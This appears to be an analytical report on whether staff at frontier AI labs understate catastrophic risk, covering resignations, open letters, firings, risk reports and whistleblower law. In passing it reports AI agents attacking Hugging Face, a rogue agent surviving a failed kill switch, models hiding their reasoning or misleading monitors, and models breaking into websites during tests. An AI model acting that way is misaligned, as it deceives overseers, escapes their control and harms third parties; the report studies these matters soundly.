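Coxon's opinion did change while he worked at Anthropic, where he had moved earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. According to Reporter.gr, he found its efforts sincere but concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at most tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. He became more worried at a lab where critics might expect staff to become comfortable. The change may not have much to do with Anthropic, though, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about halfway through his four months at Anthropic, and people outside the labs could read about that too. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but was worried about what competition would make it do later.

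Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their public words to sound reasonable, and that he has heard the same people express fear in private. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed his thread in Turkish, and Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* printed it in Croatian. His account is direct testimony that a reporting gap exists and makes the public figures too low, but it is also hearsay. He named nobody and gave no numbers, and anyone who resigns in alarm would like to think that former colleagues secretly agree. Two former colleagues did back him on the size of the danger while keeping their jobs, so at least some of what he described could be said publicly.

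### David Robinson

Among the people who recently left AI labs, Robinson is the most relevant to what labs publish about risk, because he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. In his three and a half years there, he oversaw the reports for 12 major launches and helped draft the framework OpenAI uses to judge dangerous abilities, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

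In September 2026, while still employed at OpenAI, David Robinson posted that the company was changing a lot, but that he couldn't tell whether it was "changing fast enough" (quoted in Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*). Within weeks he had resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In it he agreed with others who had recently left that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough".

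The first statement expresses a doubt, and the second states the same concern as a conclusion. Because they came so close together, a reporting gap is the natural explanation, but he may also have seen new evidence, since OpenAI had several incidents that summer and autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* mentions one in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. He may also have still been making up his mind when he wrote the September post, in which case he was reporting his uncertainty honestly. The same article reports that he thought it nearly impossible to change the company's thinking from inside because everything moved so fast.

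Robinson criticised OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear. He traced it to "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", in a passage in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. He thought that systems much more capable than today's would first need new science to make sure they choose safely when nobody is watching. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

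In the passages that Mint quotes, he doesn't accuse OpenAI of making him falsify a report. Even if he thought the company was careless, he wouldn't necessarily have said so in the safety reports he wrote, because a system card describes the tests on one model and wouldn't normally cover a company's culture. All 12 reports could have been accurate and still have left out what worried him most.

### Resignations about something else

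News stories about departures often combine different complaints. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* includes Sharma's letter in a wave of safety warnings from staff, but also notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving. According to Tech Brew (2026), he warned about more than AI in the letter and planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. He gave no estimate of alignment difficulty or catastrophic risk to compare with an earlier one.

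Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned from OpenAI that same week, objecting to advertising in ChatGPT. She feared that a company which had collected so many people's private thoughts would find reasons to exploit them. That may be a serious problem, but it isn't evidence about whether OpenAI's staff understate the risk of losing control of AI.

### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Statements from people joining a lab could be better evidence than statements from people leaving, because new hires can write down what they think before the company has any influence on them. Carlsmith did this at length in the November 2025 post about his move to Anthropic. He had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, and Anthropic had hired him to help design the character of its AI model, Claude.

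He stated his views clearly enough for others to check them later. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and said there was a serious chance that Anthropic would play an important part in that destruction. He didn't think any company had an adequate plan for aligning AI far more capable than people, and spending a year working out the best plan he could had made him more pessimistic. He thought trying to build such AI could be justified only by the likelihood that someone else would build it anyway. He supported the right kind of global restraint on building it.

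Carlsmith expected his job at Anthropic to distort what he said and believed. He listed rules on communication, informal social pressure, confidential information and lack of time as threats to his public writing. He also worried that the company might be an echo chamber, and that he might come to rely on the salary or shares.

As a precaution, he agreed with Anthropic before joining that he would need its approval only for writing about his own work there. He could write freely about everything else if he made clear that he was speaking for himself, although he would keep the communications staff informally updated. He also planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with Anthropic. He accepted shares for the time being, but planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to have the shares lose value. If he couldn't write what he wanted, he would treat that as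 a strong reason to quit.

Carlsmith declined to promise that his views would never move towards those of his new colleagues at Anthropic. This was reasonable, because keeping such a promise could mean ignoring what he learned there. But it makes a later change in his views harder to interpret. He thought he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, so his colleagues' influence should lower his estimate of the risk, as would reassuring evidence from inside the company.

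In one footnote, he describes a reason for holding back that he accepted before he started. He thought Anthropic should choose carefully when to use up credibility by warning of danger, because people give its technical opinions unusual weight. An employee who agrees may keep quiet about a moderate worry for reasons that seem entirely public-spirited.

The agreement has not stopped Carlsmith from writing about awkward subjects. His homepage lists a piece on slowing down AI and another on philosophical questions that AIs will face, both apparently published since he joined, as well as a talk from December 2025. To find out whether his beliefs have changed, someone would have to ask him the questions from his 2025 post again after he has spent a few years at the company.

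### How much estimates move anyway

Very few people have published comparable numbers on both sides of a move, and those who have also show how unsteady such numbers are.

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10% without having changed employers. If he had left a lab between the two estimates, people would probably have taken the increase as proof that the lab had kept him from giving a higher number.

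Christiano's two figures are further apart. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, while he worked at OpenAI, he guessed that failures of alignment reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and said he had more or less made the number up. In 2023, two years after he left, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. These figures measure different things, since a takeover might not destroy all the value of the future and alignment could fail without a takeover. He also warned in 2023 that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

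If someone picked among those three answers at random each time, their figures in two interviews would differ two times out of three, by at least 16 points, even if they had not changed their mind or employer. We therefore can't detect an effect of 5 or 10 points by comparing two numbers from one person.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

On a simple count of the table, about half of the leavers had been holding something back, but that figure means very little because people who leave and then speak are an unusual group.

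Suppose that 100 safety researchers leave labs and that 30 of them had kept a serious worry from the public. If half of those 30 publish a statement revealing it, and one in ten of the other 70 publishes a statement, the public sees 22 statements, of which 15 (68%) reveal a withheld worry. If instead the 30 mostly fear the consequences and only three of them speak, while half of the other 70 post a friendly farewell, the public sees 38 statements, of which three (8%) reveal a withheld worry. In both cases, 30% of the researchers who left had withheld a worry. The rate among those who stayed might have been higher or lower.

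Most departures leave no such record. Fortune's 2024 article names seven researchers besides Schulman who had left OpenAI, and few of them are known for explaining their departure publicly. Mint's list of ten senior people who left OpenAI in 2026 includes its heads of safety systems and ethics and its chief marketing officer. The list gives their titles but doesn't say why they left.

Researchers who leave a lab without comment may still speak out later. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, left in November 2024 but didn't say so publicly until late January 2025, when he called the race to build human-level AI a very risky gamble. Anyone counting at the end of 2024 how many departing researchers had spoken out would have classed him as silent.

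People who leave a lab have incentives too. Dramatic warnings attract attention, and Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day. People who have given up a well-paid job have a reason to believe that the danger justified leaving, just as those who stay have a reason to believe that it doesn't. Some who left now earn their living from concern about AI. Kokotajlo went on to run an organisation that publishes forecasts of rapid AI progress, and Brundage founded an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Eleven days after he criticised OpenAI, Leike announced that he was joining its closest rival.

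Other incentives make former employees more polite. They may still own shares, want to return to the industry or need favours from their old employer. When Brundage left, OpenAI offered to fund his next project and give him early access to models. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because he thought it might compromise his independence.

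## Can researchers warn publicly and keep their jobs?

Coxon and Robinson gave their harshest judgments as they were leaving. But several people who still worked at the labs in September 2026 also said, under their own names, that AI might kill everyone. These employees' statements are the strongest evidence against the idea that labs suppress pessimism.

### Warnings from people who stayed

In November 2025, while leading alignment work at Anthropic, Hubinger published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He argued that good results so far reveal little about the difficult part, because researchers can still check what current models do by reading their output, and the misbehaviour they have caught was easy to catch. He thought alignment could well be as hard as the Apollo programme, and possibly close to as hard as P versus NP.

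He also said he had lowered his estimate of the chance of catastrophe from models that become misaligned simply by learning to predict text, from 5–10% in early 2024 to 1–5%. His biggest worry in 2024, at 20–25%, was trial-and-error training on long tasks such as running a business, which rewards a model for gathering money and influence. It was still his biggest worry, because labs had done so little of this training that they had hardly tested the danger. Lowering an estimate only where the evidence had improved is how an honest forecaster would behave.

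Hubinger thanks two of Anthropic's co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, among others, for comments and discussion. Anthropic evidently lets a senior researcher publish a pessimistic assessment that its leaders know about. But Hubinger doesn't ask much of the company in the essay. He mostly recommends more research, and he calls having AI do much of it "a very good plan".

His reply to Coxon on 8 September 2026 was blunter. Nolan reports that he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic wasn't clearly on track to get a plan for aligning superintelligence. The ID of his post on X dates it to about 6:30 p.m. in California, roughly an hour and a half after Coxon announced his resignation. That left little time for lawyers or communications staff to approve it.

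Samuel Marks, his colleague at Anthropic, posted the same evening and said he was speaking for himself. He wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". In his view, companies keep building them anyway because they face commercial pressure and fear less responsible competitors. Both men were talking about how hard alignment is, and labs have more to gain from optimism about that than about any other subject.

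Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because senior staff see more test results and many of Anthropic's early employees joined because they feared AI. Junior staff may also seem less concerned to him because they tell a team leader less than they tell each other. If Marks is right, the well-known people who speak for Anthropic are more worried than the average employee, and their public risk estimates could be higher than the average employee's private estimate even if each of them understates their own.

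Staff at other labs also spoke up that week. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to "slow down", according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that Friday that he was "worried that AI will kill us all". Nanda had described a lab that vets interviews closely, but employees seem to have more freedom in written posts.

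### The July letter

Six weeks earlier, a much larger group had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026. It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

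The appeal to Washington had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison reported 1,324 a few days later, and Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who signed, later put the total at 1,386. She guessed that this was about 8–10% of all frontier lab employees, which implies a combined staff of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. Wang and two colleagues wrote in a letter that nearly 400 of the signers worked at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*.

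Signing the letter reveals very little about someone's risk estimate, since a researcher who puts the risk at 2% and one who puts it at 50% could both agree to every sentence. The letter doesn't mention extinction or give a probability, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it doesn't call for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague. Zvi Mowshowitz, the commentator quoted earlier, saw this as skilful drafting. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, he argues that leaving out the full scale of the danger let people sign without endorsing a particular view of it.

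Signing the letter was also fairly safe. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's Shengjia Zhao had all signed by the first afternoon. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter in statements to CNN. Even so, nearly a quarter of the first day's signers withheld their names.

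The personal comments that some signers added are more revealing, but akrolsmir's copy of the letter has only 76 of them for 1,171 signatures. Leo Gao, who named OpenAI as his employer, went well beyond what the letter asked him to endorse. He described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", in which AI builds ever better AI, and wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow it down. Micah Carroll, who also works at OpenAI, expressed a milder worry that efforts to reduce the risks may not keep up with new models.

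### Group chats and unnamed sources

Some of the best evidence that employees had been holding back in public comes from messages that Anthropic employees sent each other after Coxon resigned. One wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", and added that it was "just public-facing now". Another wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public" and called that a good thing. The Irish Times published both messages in an article that draws on interviews with a dozen employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google.

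Nobody wrote these messages for the public, so they are better evidence of a reporting gap than a former employee's memory would be. But there are only two of them, and worried people may have been more likely to join that chat. The messages also don't show whether colleagues had been saying that AI could kill everyone, that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, or both.

Connor Leahy, US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the newspaper that people had long kept quiet because they feared looking "too alarmist, too extreme". His organisation benefits if people believe that many lab employees silently support its views. If he is right, some of the silence had little to do with employers, because university researchers can also fear looking alarmist.

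Some staff wanted to organise. Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to help employees "hold a company to its safety commitments", and she urged people who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage. An employee is harder to dismiss when fifty colleagues make the same demand.

On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described debates inside both companies, based on accounts from more than two dozen unnamed sources. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop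 training new models. Several employees also felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

Anonymity alone doesn't show why these people withheld their names. Employees aren't usually allowed to describe unreleased models to journalists, so they would have needed anonymity for that even at a company that welcomed every opinion. Calling executives out of touch reveals no trade secret, so the people who did that more likely feared annoying the executives, though some may not have wanted to embarrass colleagues.

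The article can't show how common these views are. Two dozen people would be about half a percent of Anthropic's staff alone, and some of the sources didn't work at either company. Reporters also tend to hear from people with a complaint. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might hold models back even if that hurt the company. Anthropic's reply does little to contradict what the sources said about the difficulty.

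The statements suggest that whether employees attach their names to a warning depends more on its subject than on how pessimistic it is. Employees have said under their own names that AI could kill everyone and that nobody knows how to align much more capable systems, but they have mostly stayed anonymous when saying that their own executives don't understand the danger or that their company should stop training models.

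### Why they spoke in September

The sudden frankness has at least three possible explanations. Staff may have been responding to new evidence, following each other's example, or waiting until their leaders had made it safe to speak. The order of events in 2026 helps distinguish between these explanations.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic says it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI work |
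| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| Week of 20 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | *Pacing the Frontier* appears; Altman says on a podcast that "we may have to pace" AI development |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research publish their findings on the attack |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns; Hubinger and Marks respond that evening |
| 11 September | Kirsch posts his warning |
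| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress; Altman and Musk agree |

New evidence clearly mattered. Coxon called the METR report "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment" and resigned less than two weeks later, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. The July letter appeared about a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. But the letter is about automated research rather than the attack, and the organisers may have started before the disclosure, since gathering more than a thousand signatures takes time. Evidence explains the general alarm better than the exact timing, because nothing new about alignment emerged on the evening of 8 September.

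Hubinger and Marks were both responding to a colleague, Coxon, that evening. Hubinger's post began, "Jacob is correct here". In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how one person's action can lead others to act. Suppose five researchers all privately put the risk at 15%. One will say so whatever the others do, another will speak once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on. All five soon speak. If the first had stayed quiet, nobody would have spoken, even though all five held the same opinion.

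This mechanism can hide a widely shared worry for years and then reveal it in a week. It can also exaggerate worry, because once alarm becomes normal, people who are only slightly worried may use stronger words to fit in. John Schulman, who now works at Thinking Machines, had the benefit of revealing shared worry in mind when he signed the July letter. He wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

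In September, Hubinger, Marks and Kirsch all posted before Amodei's essay appeared, which doesn't fit well with the idea that staff waited for permission. But leaders had already made much of this safe to say. Amodei had publicly put the chance of things going very badly at 25% a year earlier, and he had signed the July letter. Altman said again on 29 July that he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An Anthropic employee who wrote "above 10%" in September gave a less alarming number than Amodei's 25%, though they were answering different questions.

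The sequence therefore fits better with people following each other's lead than with people waiting for a signal that week. New evidence had already alarmed them, and earlier statements by leaders had made it less risky to say so. Hubinger and Marks did go further than their leaders in how plainly they said that nobody knew how to align more capable systems.

### What happened to people who spoke

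Hubinger apparently suffered no serious penalty for his post. Mills still identified him as Anthropic's alignment lead eleven weeks later. But a lab can punish researchers in ways the press rarely reports, such as passing them over for promotion or giving their project less computing power, so keeping a job doesn't prove that a researcher wasn't punished for speaking.

In October 2025, staff of small non-profits said that OpenAI had sent them subpoenas after they criticised it. Joshua Achiam, then the company's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career" he would say that this didn't seem great. OpenAI disbanded his team the following February and made him chief futurist, but no public evidence links that change to his remark. The remark shows that a fairly senior employee thought criticising the company's conduct might harm his career. It doesn't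 establish that he was right, and he wasn't talking about the risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI did fire Aschenbrenner in 2024, over the alleged leak described earlier. He claims the real reason was that he took security concerns to the board, which OpenAI denies. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (2026), Mowshowitz finds Aschenbrenner's account credible and adds that, according to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI explicitly told him which action got him fired.

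The most serious allegation of retaliation from 2026 also concerns OpenAI. Around 1 October, the company fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had all recently expressed alarm in public posts, which Mowshowitz collected. Balesni had written that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", but very happy that the company let him say so. Wang had written that the rush towards self-improving AI was extremely dangerous.

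According to Hindustan Times, the case began with a leak to the technology site The Information, which reported on 1 September that OpenAI's newest model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's security team later questioned several employees, including these three, and asked to see their personal phones. Investigators suspected that somebody had passed secrets about model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, the outside researcher who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt denies being the source of any such leak to The Information.

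All three researchers say they never shared confidential information with outsiders. Their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ, and the company has responded to some of the details.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | What OpenAI says about it |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked secrets | It hadn't approved the messaging app Signal, but using it wasn't the only reason for the firings |
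| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | The same |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | The access itself wasn't the problem |

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that Korbak was the company's technical contact for the METR investigation. Wang said she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access to the inbox, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described. It declined to say what the breach was, citing the privacy of employment matters, and said it had never dismissed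 anyone for raising concerns.

It looks suspicious that three outspoken researchers lost their jobs on the same day, but the leak investigation could have led to that even if nobody at OpenAI cared what they had posted. A company looking for a leak to an outside safety researcher will question the staff who talk to such researchers, and those employees are also among the most likely to say publicly that AI is dangerous.

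A better test is whether OpenAI enforced its rules equally. Korbak said using disappearing messages is a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, so many colleagues may have broken the same rule. The researchers' claim of a pretext is much stronger if OpenAI only warned salespeople or engineers who used Signal with outsiders, and weaker if it fired them too. Only OpenAI knows which it did, and the undisclosed breach, if real and serious, could matter more than how equally the rules were enforced.

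Neither side says that OpenAI fired anyone for giving a high estimate of catastrophic risk. Balesni believes the reason was "prioritising safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI", which in his case included campaigning inside the company against model designs that hide their reasoning. His case, like Aschenbrenner's, involved information passing to outside researchers. An employee could conclude that it is fairly safe to post a risk estimate but not to help outsiders examine the evidence behind it. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

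The firings can keep colleagues quiet even if the researchers are wrong about why they were fired. Three people would be about 0.75% of the nearly 400 OpenAI staff who reportedly signed the July letter. A colleague who thought the retaliation claim had an even chance of being true might put the added risk of losing their job at nearly 0.4%. For someone with $26 million in unvested shares, as in the earlier Anthropic example, that is an expected loss of about $100,000. The risk is surely lower for someone who only signs a letter, and probably higher for someone who works closely with METR while arguing with managers.

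Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but Mowshowitz also noticed that nobody working at OpenAI had commented on the dismissals. Anthropic employees, by contrast, had backed Coxon within hours. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people at OpenAI could agree that AI is dangerous without knowing whether three colleagues had broken a rule. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that at the end of October, twenty Democratic members of the House asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

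### Senior and junior staff

The people who have spoken most freely without apparent harm tend to lead teams. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, and Marks leads its Cognitive Oversight team, which checks what goes on inside a model as well as how it behaves. Firing either of them for a post about extinction would make international news and damage the reputation for safety that helps Anthropic recruit. A junior researcher's dismissal might get no attention.

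Senior people can also better judge how much they can say publicly. They know which executives agree with them, can show them a draft first, and have often seen what happened to someone who went too far, while a researcher who joined six months ago has to guess. The newer researcher also usually has a larger share of their equity unvested, and has had less time to build savings or a reputation that would lead to another job.

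Seniority doesn't fully protect researchers. Balesni and Korbak lost their jobs at OpenAI even though they were well known outside the company. They were known for an influential 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, which they co-led before joining OpenAI. Its co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. But Balesni and Korbak didn't have a long history inside the company.

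A lab's tolerance for researchers' warnings may also depend on who their colleagues are. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic describe its occasional struggle to keep a safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, where people routinely discussed their estimates of the probability of extinction. A new manager hired from a software company may find such talk strange or disloyal. Anthropic says it remains true to its original vision.

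The July letter could provide a rough check. If the organisers recorded job titles, they could publish how many signers at each level withheld their names, without identifying anyone. If junior staff withheld theirs much more often than team leaders, that would suggest they feel less protected, although some may have been worried about what a future employer would find online.

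## Which safeguards make statements from inside more reliable?

Hubinger and Marks were giving personal opinions when they warned about AI in September 2026. The labs' official judgements appear in system cards, which accompany new models, and in risk reports. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its released models and any internal ones that it thinks pose significantly greater risks.

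### Who writes and approves a risk report

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, internal experts assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. After that, the board and the trust that elects most of its members receive the report and the internal comments. Anthropic needs their approval only if its decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

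The people who draft the report therefore work for the company, and the person who approves it owned about $19–20 billion of the company's shares at the listing. Researchers who disagree can at least get written objections to the directors. The public usually doesn't see those objections, although Anthropic has shown that it can publish them. It released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with named authors, an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, and an independent review by METR.

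Anthropic also removes some material from the public version, such as trade secrets and details that could help someone cause harm. Since a July 2026 update, it has had to disclose each redaction. The same update reduced the number of people guaranteed to see the full text from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200, about 4% of the company. As a result, fewer employees may be able to tell whether the public version is misleading.

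The August 2026 report runs to 186 pages, and an outsider can follow its argument about misalignment without being able to check much of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains how Anthropic breaks the risk down. It considers misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each, it multiplies:

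Risk = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

The total risk is the sum of the three results, but the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the main conclusions in words rather than numbers. For example, severe unknown misalignment of the widespread kind is "very unlikely", and safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. One reader might take this to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and safeguards that work 80% of the time, which leaves a risk of 0.2%. Another might assume 5% and 60%, which leaves 2%. Verbal ratings also leave a lot to judgement, and the forensic experts described earlier showed the most bias on the scoring tool that relied most on their judgement.

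Mowshowitz found several of the claims about training hard to evaluate from outside. He also doubted that Anthropic would notice a model behaving badly. During one set of tests, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered the incidents only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. He was inclined to call the risk "medium". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar complaint about an earlier model. It argues that the card was in places more reassuring than its evidence justified, but doesn't claim the model was unsafe.

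Even so, Anthropic has included information in these reports that a company trying to look good would have left out. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August that filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed so much that it didn't have to, though neither he nor anyone else outside the company can tell what it left out.

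### "Low" and "above 10%"

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5. Two weeks earlier, its alignment science lead, Hubinger, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. A reader could easily conclude that either he or the company was insincere.

But the two assessments differ in scope. The card's rating comes from the August risk report, which covers only models that existed by 15 July, although it includes the harm those models might do by corrupting their successors. Hubinger's estimate covers everything any company builds over ten years, possibly including systems far more capable than people.

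Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% this year and grows by half every year as models become more capable. It would reach 3.8% in the tenth year, and the chance of one during the decade would be about 11%. Someone who believed these invented figures could sincerely say that the risk is low now and that it is above 10% over the decade.

Hubinger seems to have drawn this distinction between current models and more capable ones for some time. He was one of the two internal reviewers of the 2025 pilot report, which put the risk from that summer's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". He made the same distinction in his essay on alignment, published a month later.

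This doesn't prove that the card's rating is right, or that everyone who worked on it agreed. Anthropic doesn't attach a number to "low", so two researchers who put the risk at 0.1% and 2% might both accept the word.

Someone who read only the card's rating would miss Hubinger's most important point, that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. They would also miss that Anthropic recently raised its assessment of the risk. Anthropic wrote that its assessment "remains" low, but it had called the risk "very low" until August. In the card for its previous release, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

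The mention of outside testing could also mislead a hurried reader. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR as one of the model's external testers, and in the next sentence calls the model the company's best yet on an internal alignment audit. But METR (2026) didn't assess alignment. It had ten working days to study whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

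A lab could make these documents more informative by publishing the range of its researchers' estimates alongside the official rating. Anthropic came close in August, when it wrote that its staff had no consensus on how likely automated research was to cause severe harm, but it didn't say how far apart their estimates were.

### The "Right to Warn" principles

In June 2024, shortly after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda was the only current lab employee who signed by name.

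The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

- They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested equity.
- They would set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would let staff raise such concerns publicly, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

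The first principle addresses contracts and money, and the next two address self-censorship. The fourth is the most demanding because it would sometimes let an employee decide that a danger justified revealing a secret. A company would have good reason to worry about mistaken or careless disclosures. But without a principle like this, a researcher who publishes an alarming conclusion may still have to withhold the test result behind it.

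No frontier lab appears to have adopted all four principles. Anthropic now promises that non-disparagement terms won't stop anyone from raising safety concerns, and it accepts anonymous reports, but it makes no promise like the fourth principle. The letter probably didn't prompt the first big changes, because OpenAI and, by its own account, Anthropic had begun dropping their non-disparagement terms before it was published.

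### What the law protects

The letter's signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many dangers of AI were not yet regulated. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap.

According to Counsel Stack's text of the law, it forbids retaliation against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that a developer has broken the law's rules, or that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law doesn't list journalists, the public or outside evaluators.

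The law defines "catastrophic risk" more narrowly than people in this debate do. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* requires a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as an autonomous cyberattack, help with a biological weapon, or a model escaping its developer's control. A general belief that alignment methods will fail on some future system probably doesn't qualify.

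The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which addresses understatement more directly. A covered researcher who thinks a risk report contains such a statement could tell the attorney general. However, the ban exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. It could therefore cover a deliberate lie, but would rarely apply to an executive whose stake in the company had led them to sincerely underestimate the risk.

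It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the definition, which includes only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities almost certainly qualifies, but one who studies alignment theory might not. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities, so the definition matters most when an employee reports a danger that involves no legal violation.

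The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* objects that the law leaves individual employees responsible for telling the state about a specific and substantial danger, because it doesn't require the company to do so. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, agree that the law puts a heavy burden on staff, but think the state could improve matters by how it interprets the text.

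No public case has yet tested these protections. The first official evidence should come in 2027, when the attorney general must start publishing anonymized annual summaries of employees' reports. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that staff saw few dangers or that they didn't trust the law.

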